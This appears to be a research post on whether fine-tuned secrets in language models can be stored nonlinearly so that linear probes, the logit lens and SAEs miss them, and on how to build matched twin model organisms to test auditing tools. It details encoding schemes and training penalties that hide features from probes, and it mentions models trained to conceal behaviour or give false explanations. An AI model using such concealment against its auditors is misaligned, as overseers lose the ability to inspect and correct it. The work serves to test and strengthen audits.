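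Nonlinear probes can also fail on onion representations. Both a linear probe and a small neural network failed to predict the whole sequence at once. A probe designed to remove one symbol at a time, starting with the largest, was almost perfect. A failed nonlinear probe may therefore mean only that the code takes several steps to read.

A model could store a secret word in the simpler codes by numbering the possible words and storing the number in binary. Five digits are enough for the 20 Taboo words, and 18 are enough for Gemma's whole vocabulary. Each digit would need one coordinate in a magnitude code, a pair of directions in an XOR code, or a small group of coordinates in a shell code. A shell code could instead give each word its own radius, but many radii would be hard to tell apart in noisy activations.

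The logit lens would miss digits stored along directions unrelated to words, but a magnitude code that used the word directions would be easier to catch. Suppose a model gave "moon" and "flag" strengths of −1 or +1 and its secret, "gold", a strength of −2 or +2. When the strength of "gold" was positive, the logit lens would tend to rank it above the other two, so an auditor who collected readings from several prompts could probably spot it.

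### Hiding a secret that never varies

A Taboo model's secret is the same on every prompt, so a nonlinear code for it needs something else to vary. With the magnitude code, $x$ is always −2 or +2 in a "yes" model and −1 or +1 in a "no" model. If the sign changes from prompt to prompt, no weighted sum would separate the two models well, but if it were always positive, a threshold at 1.5 would separate them perfectly. An XOR code likewise needs its two bits to vary together, and a shell code needs a varying direction.

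In BlueDot's classifier, the sign depended on whether the text mentioned a food. Another solver reversed part of the activation accordingly, and a linear probe's accuracy on "country" rose from 43 to 93 per cent. An auditor could sometimes get the same benefit by accident, because ten paraphrases of "Give me a hint!" might all produce the same sign. The secret would then be linearly readable on those prompts, though not on more varied ones.

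Tools that average the activation difference over many texts could also miss the secret, because the sign of $x$ varies and its average is zero in both models. The average of $x^2$ would still differ, at 4 in the "yes" model and 1 in the "no" model. With an XOR code, the two bits would always agree in one model and always differ in the other. An auditor could look for such changes by comparing how coordinates vary, singly and in pairs, in the fine-tuned and original models. Fine-tuning would probably change many of these statistics for reasons unrelated to the secret, and the auditor would still have to work out which word the code stood for.

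## Could fine-tuning be designed to store a secret nonlinearly?

Researchers can train a small classifier to store a feature nonlinearly, but a linear copy tends to remain unless the training penalizes it. Most of the evidence comes from the last task in BlueDot's puzzle, which asked entrants to train a model with an even stranger representation than the original's. This approach is much less certain to work for a secret in a language model.

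### Teaching a classifier a chosen shape

One entrant kept the puzzle's five-layer design and reserved three of the 64 numbers at the puzzle layer to encode whether a text mentions a country. The entrant tried two shapes. In one, texts that mention a country lie on a small sphere and all other texts lie on a larger sphere around it. In the other, the texts form a tube around one turn of a helix, with country texts closer to the central curve. Both kinds of text spread along the whole shape, so only the distance from the spheres' center or the tube's central curve distinguishes them.

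At first, the training rewarded correct answers on all eight features and correct distances for "country". The classifier learned the sphere almost perfectly, and distance from the sphere's centre predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.9998. But a linear probe on the whole layer predicted "country" with the same AUC.

The classifier also barely used the sphere. The entrant replaced the three numbers with values typical of country texts, then with values typical of other texts. The classifier's score for "country" differed by about 0.02 between the two, which would move a probability of 50 per cent by only half a percentage point.

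The entrant then penalized linear readability and trained the later layers to answer from the shape.

| | Sphere, before | Sphere, after | Helix, before | Helix, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC from distance alone | 0.9998 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 | 0.9940 |
| AUC of a linear probe | 0.9998 | 0.574 | 0.9997 | 0.671 |
| Change in "country" score when the shape's numbers are replaced | 0.02 | 3.08 | 0.04 | 1.90 |
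| Classifier's mean AUC on all eight features | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.974 |

A change of 3.08 would move a probability of 50 per cent to about 96 per cent. Training probably put little pressure on the later layers to learn a harder way to read the secret while an easy linear one was available. However, the penalty and the extra training of those layers began together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

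A further stage penalized linear copies in the layer's other 61 numbers. The linear probe's AUC fell to 0.599 for the helix but rose to 0.620 for the sphere, and the classifier's mean AUC dropped again, to 0.958 for the helix and 0.967 for the sphere. By then the classifiers relied heavily on the shapes: setting the three numbers to zero reduced the AUC for "country" to 0.57 with the helix and 0.53 with the sphere.

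### Shapes that failed and copies that remained

Another entrant penalized linear readability without specifying what shape the representation should take. The classifier put the country texts in two clusters with the other texts between them, which resembles a magnitude code where large magnitudes mean "yes". A linear probe had an AUC of 0.519, and a nonlinear probe had an AUC of 0.974.

The same entrant then tried to make the country texts form two separate disks. The texts merged into a single cloud instead, and the linear probe's AUC rose to 0.650. The entrant suggests that the two disks pulled on each text equally, so the classifier placed the texts between them. Rewarding the shape more heavily might have produced the disks, but it would probably have reduced accuracy or concealment.

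*Solving the BlueDot puzzle* describes an attempt to store sentiment as a ring, with positive texts on a circle and negative ones at its centre. When the ring occupied two dimensions of an ordinary layer, distance from the centre identified sentiment with a score of 0.98, but a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 0.93. Stronger attempts to suppress the linearly readable copy of sentiment damaged the rest of the layer.

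The solvers then moved the ring into two reserved coordinates of the change from one layer to the next. They call the result "absolute linear blindness", but this is true only of those two coordinates. They could still recover sentiment with linear probes from every full layer they tested and from the full 64-number change.

A more elaborate entry stored the answer in one of eight coordinates, and three other features of the text determined which one. A linear probe on the layer was right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 98.9 per cent for the classifier itself, but a quadratic probe could read the answer with a score of about 0.99. Earlier versions had also kept nonlinear copies of the answer in the other coordinates, which a penalty on linear readability alone would not have removed.

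### Why a language model would be harder

The original puzzle model hid "country" from linear probes at only one layer. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and its residual stream carries information from each layer to the next. On a 20-token prompt, an auditor could look for the secret at 840 combinations of layer and token, and would need to find a linear copy at only one of them to read it.

The entrants also trained their layers from scratch for eight simple features. A language model already has a direction for "gold" and needs it for ordinary text about gold. Fine-tuning would have to stop the model from using that direction for the secret without damaging the direction's other uses.

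A Taboo model's secret word also never changes, so a penalty on linear readability would have no difference between prompts to reduce. One solution would be to teach one model several secrets and use a neutral label in the prompt, such as the game number, to select one.

The secret must eventually affect which words the model writes. When a model whose secret is "gold" is about to write the hint "medal", its last activation has to favour that word linearly, and a probe could use this signal to tell that the secret is "gold" rather than "moon". No training could remove the signal without also removing the hint. A nonlinear code could therefore last only until the model turns the secret into particular words. Just before a reply, when the next word might be "It" whatever the secret is, the code could in principle remain nonlinear at every layer.

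Even if all this worked, the code might not last, since training on 500 ordinary chat examples removed most of the hidden-instruction model's behaviour.

Fine-tuning can, however, arrange a language model's activations in a chosen shape. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B to count forward through the calendar, for example to name the month four months after June. They rewarded the model only for placing its layer-18 activations along chosen circles, never for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, about the same as the 71.9 per cent from training on the answers. On a second task, predicting where lines of text should break, arranging activations along a helix cut the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 4.6.

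The coordinates of a point on a circle or helix can be recovered with weighted sums, so these shapes, though curved, are not nonlinear codes in the sense used here. In the months task, training mainly sharpened circles the model already had.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, June 2026) provides more direct evidence that a language model can hold a nonlinear secret. It reports that five language models were fine-tuned to carry secrets that linear and small nonlinear probes missed, but that both kinds of probe recovered the secrets with a changed test set.

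### What a useful test model needs

An auditor's test model needs a known secret, and the auditor needs proof that the model uses it. The model's behaviour provides part of that proof. In their work on training model organisms (October 2026), Wang and colleagues recommend also checking that the behaviour disappears when the trigger is removed. For example, a model that hints at gold in every game has not learned to select a secret from the prompt.

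To complete the proof, researchers would have to change the activations. They could take the part that carries the code on a "moon" prompt, insert it on a "gold" prompt and see whether the hints change to match. This test can fail even after successful training. When Todd and colleagues copied only the shaped coordinates from their fine-tuned model into the original, accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training had therefore produced useful changes outside the coordinates it targeted. Training a model organism could likewise store a usable copy of the secret outside the intended code.

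Next, linear probes should fail and a nonlinear probe should succeed on the same activations. Researchers should test the linear probes on several sets of differently worded prompts, at every layer up to the point where the model turns the secret into a choice of words. With 42 layers and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at each, the secret would appear readable at about two layers by chance, so researchers should confirm any success on fresh examples.

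The nonlinear probe needs the control tasks and the comparison with the original model described earlier. Without a control task, Nadaf would have wrongly counted object colours as readable in all six models.

The model should also work normally in other respects. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier studies and found that all measured the implanted behaviour, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. *Your model organisms might be fried* raised a similar concern about released models, although a commenter thought most of its evidence was weak.

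Damaging a model can change what the tools detect. In 19 small models that Wang and colleagues re-examined, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. Its success correlated with scores on a general-knowledge test (0.76) and with chat quality (0.61). If training against linear readability damaged a model, the logit lens might fail from the damage alone.

Wang and colleagues reduce damage by moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model's. For a LoRA adapter, this means multiplying its contribution by a number between 0 and 1. The method may work better for a secret stored linearly than for one stored as a magnitude code, since shrinking the adapter could also change the magnitudes that later layers have learned to distinguish.

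Finally, the secret should last, so researchers should repeat both the behavioural tests and the probes after some ordinary chat training. The model might keep hinting at gold while a linear copy of the word returns, because the new training wouldn't penalize that copy.

### A twin with a linear secret

Even if a model met all these requirements, a failed audit would be hard to interpret on its own. The auditor might have missed the secret because it was stored nonlinearly, or because they used poor prompts or chose the wrong layer. Auditing an otherwise identical model that stores the same secret linearly would help separate these explanations.

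The twins should use the secret equally often and give equally revealing hints. *The Model Organism Lottery* shows that this kind of matching is feasible. It adjusted the learning rate and amount of data so that nearly all versions of a model showed the implanted behaviour at rates within six percentage points of a reference version. It also checked that the behaviour rarely appeared in unrelated conversations, and excluded models that an investigator could partly identify from their ordinary answers.

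If the twin models are meant to differ in how they store a secret, they should also receive the same amount of training and suffer similar damage. Training could penalize the linear readability of the secret in one twin and of an irrelevant feature in the other. Researchers would then need to use probes to confirm that the secret had become nonlinear only in the first twin.

| Linear twin | Nonlinear twin | Most likely explanation |
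|---|---|---|
| Secret found | Secret found | The tool can read this code, or the models' behaviour revealed the secret |
| Secret found | Secret missed | The tool depends on linear storage |
| Secret missed | Secret missed | The audit failed for a reason unrelated to the code |
| Secret missed | Secret found | The training left some other trace in the nonlinear twin, or the result was chance |

When an auditor finds both secrets, a further audit using conversation alone can show whether the tool deserves the credit. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much any tool can add when an auditor has to predict a model's decisions:

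$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's decision on a new input $X$, $W$ is the tool's output, $D$ is the record of earlier questions and answers, and $V$ is the model's own explanation. $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about $Y$ for someone who already has $X$, $D$ and $V$. If $W$ adds none, the best possible gain is zero, however well the tool reads the activations.

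For the twins, one can subtract the success of conversation alone from the success with the tool, and then compare the two gains:

$$\Delta = (L_{\text{tool}} - L_{\text{chat}}) - (N_{\text{tool}} - N_{\text{chat}})$$

$L$ and $N$ are the success rates on the linear and nonlinear twins. Suppose auditors find the secret through conversation in 35 per cent of audits of either twin, and adding an SAE raises this to 75 per cent for the linear twin and 40 per cent for the nonlinear one. The SAE adds 40 points for the linear twin and 5 for the nonlinear one, so $\Delta$ is 35 points. That would be good evidence that the SAE's benefit depends on how the secret is stored.

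One pair of twins would not be enough, because two models can differ by accident. An auditor might find only the linear secret in each of five independent pairs. If both forms were equally easy to read, the probability of that result would be 1 in 32.

If an auditor can't find "gold" even when it lies along an ordinary direction, failing to find the nonlinear version too shows a limit of the audit and isn't evidence about nonlinear storage. Many published failures aren't evidence about it either, because they have no linear version for comparison.

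If the reverse happened and auditors found only the nonlinear secret, the training would deserve a closer look. For example, a penalty might leave unusually large activations, which an auditor could notice without being able to read the nonlinear code. A model that wasn't trained this way would lack that clue.

### Test sets that already exist

No published set of language models appears to include matched twins of this kind. Several collections meet some of the requirements.

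Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to vary how models learn a behaviour and how they learn to conceal it. *The Model Organism Lottery* comes closer to the twin design because it matches the strength of the behaviour. Neither project deliberately varied how the behaviour is stored, so many things could explain why tools read some of their models more easily than others.

With Pando, researchers know more exactly what training implanted. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave a false explanation, and others learned to give none.

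When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked as well as any white-box tool. Otherwise, tools that measure how strongly each input affects the decision improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, while the logit lens and SAEs gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the weaker tools mostly reflected which inputs were in the prompt and their values, rather than which ones mattered to the decision. This problem is different from a nonlinear code and could cause an audit to fail even if every relevant quantity were linearly decodable.

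*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP layers each produce their output by adding a small number of known vectors, so researchers can check whether a tool has found the right directions. In one test, a transcoder, which is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, found directions whose average similarity to the true ones was 53 per cent higher than an SAE's. The model is useful for comparing linear tools, but it has no planted secret and no nonlinear version.

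| Collection | Language models | What is known exactly | What varies by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | 56 | The implanted behaviour | How the model learned and concealed it |
| *The Model Organism Lottery* | 61, plus 96 distilled | The implanted behaviour and its strength | Training method |
| Pando | 720 | The full decision rule | The rule's complexity and the model's explanation |
| *Sparse Transformer* | One design | The directions each MLP can add | The tool under test |

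BlueDot's puzzle and its entries provide nonlinear features with known answers. But the models are small classifiers that weren't trained to deny anything, and any model that predicts "country" correctly reveals the answer in its output.

### Would a planted code tell us about other secrets?

The reason to build test models that store secrets nonlinearly is that auditors otherwise have no way to measure how much their tools depend on linear storage. *Three types of model organism* defines "worst-case" model organisms as models built to make a safety problem as hard as possible, and counts AuditBench among them. If a method works on such a model, researchers can be more confident that it will work on real models where the problem is easier.

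That reasoning holds only if the test is harder than reality. One commenter objected to relying on the hope that it is, and the essay's reply was that researchers need a good reason to believe it. It is not obvious what that reason would be for nonlinear codes. An auditor with labelled examples could use a quadratic probe to read a secret stored as a sphere, but might have no labels for a faint linear secret that long training had spread across many directions. The planted sphere would be harder for a linear probe to read but easier for that auditor, so success on it would not guarantee success on the linear secret.

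Researchers could also end up building tools that recognise only the shapes they planted. A researcher who tests every tool on spheres will tend to favour tools that measure distance. *Three types of model organism* suggests constructing the same phenomenon in several independent ways and looking for results that hold across all of them. For nonlinear secrets, the constructions could include magnitude codes, exclusive-or codes, shells, and nonlinear codes whose shape the training does not specify, as in the entry that produced two clumps.

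A tool that finds the linear twin's secret but misses the nonlinear one has a real blind spot, even if the code is artificial. Whether that matters in practice depends on how often other kinds of training produce nonlinear secrets. Researchers can't learn that from planted models, because the makers of those models penalize linear storage and ordinary training does not. The commenter who objected to relying on hope also pointed out that, in general, model organisms can demonstrate that a failure exists but can't prove that one doesn't.
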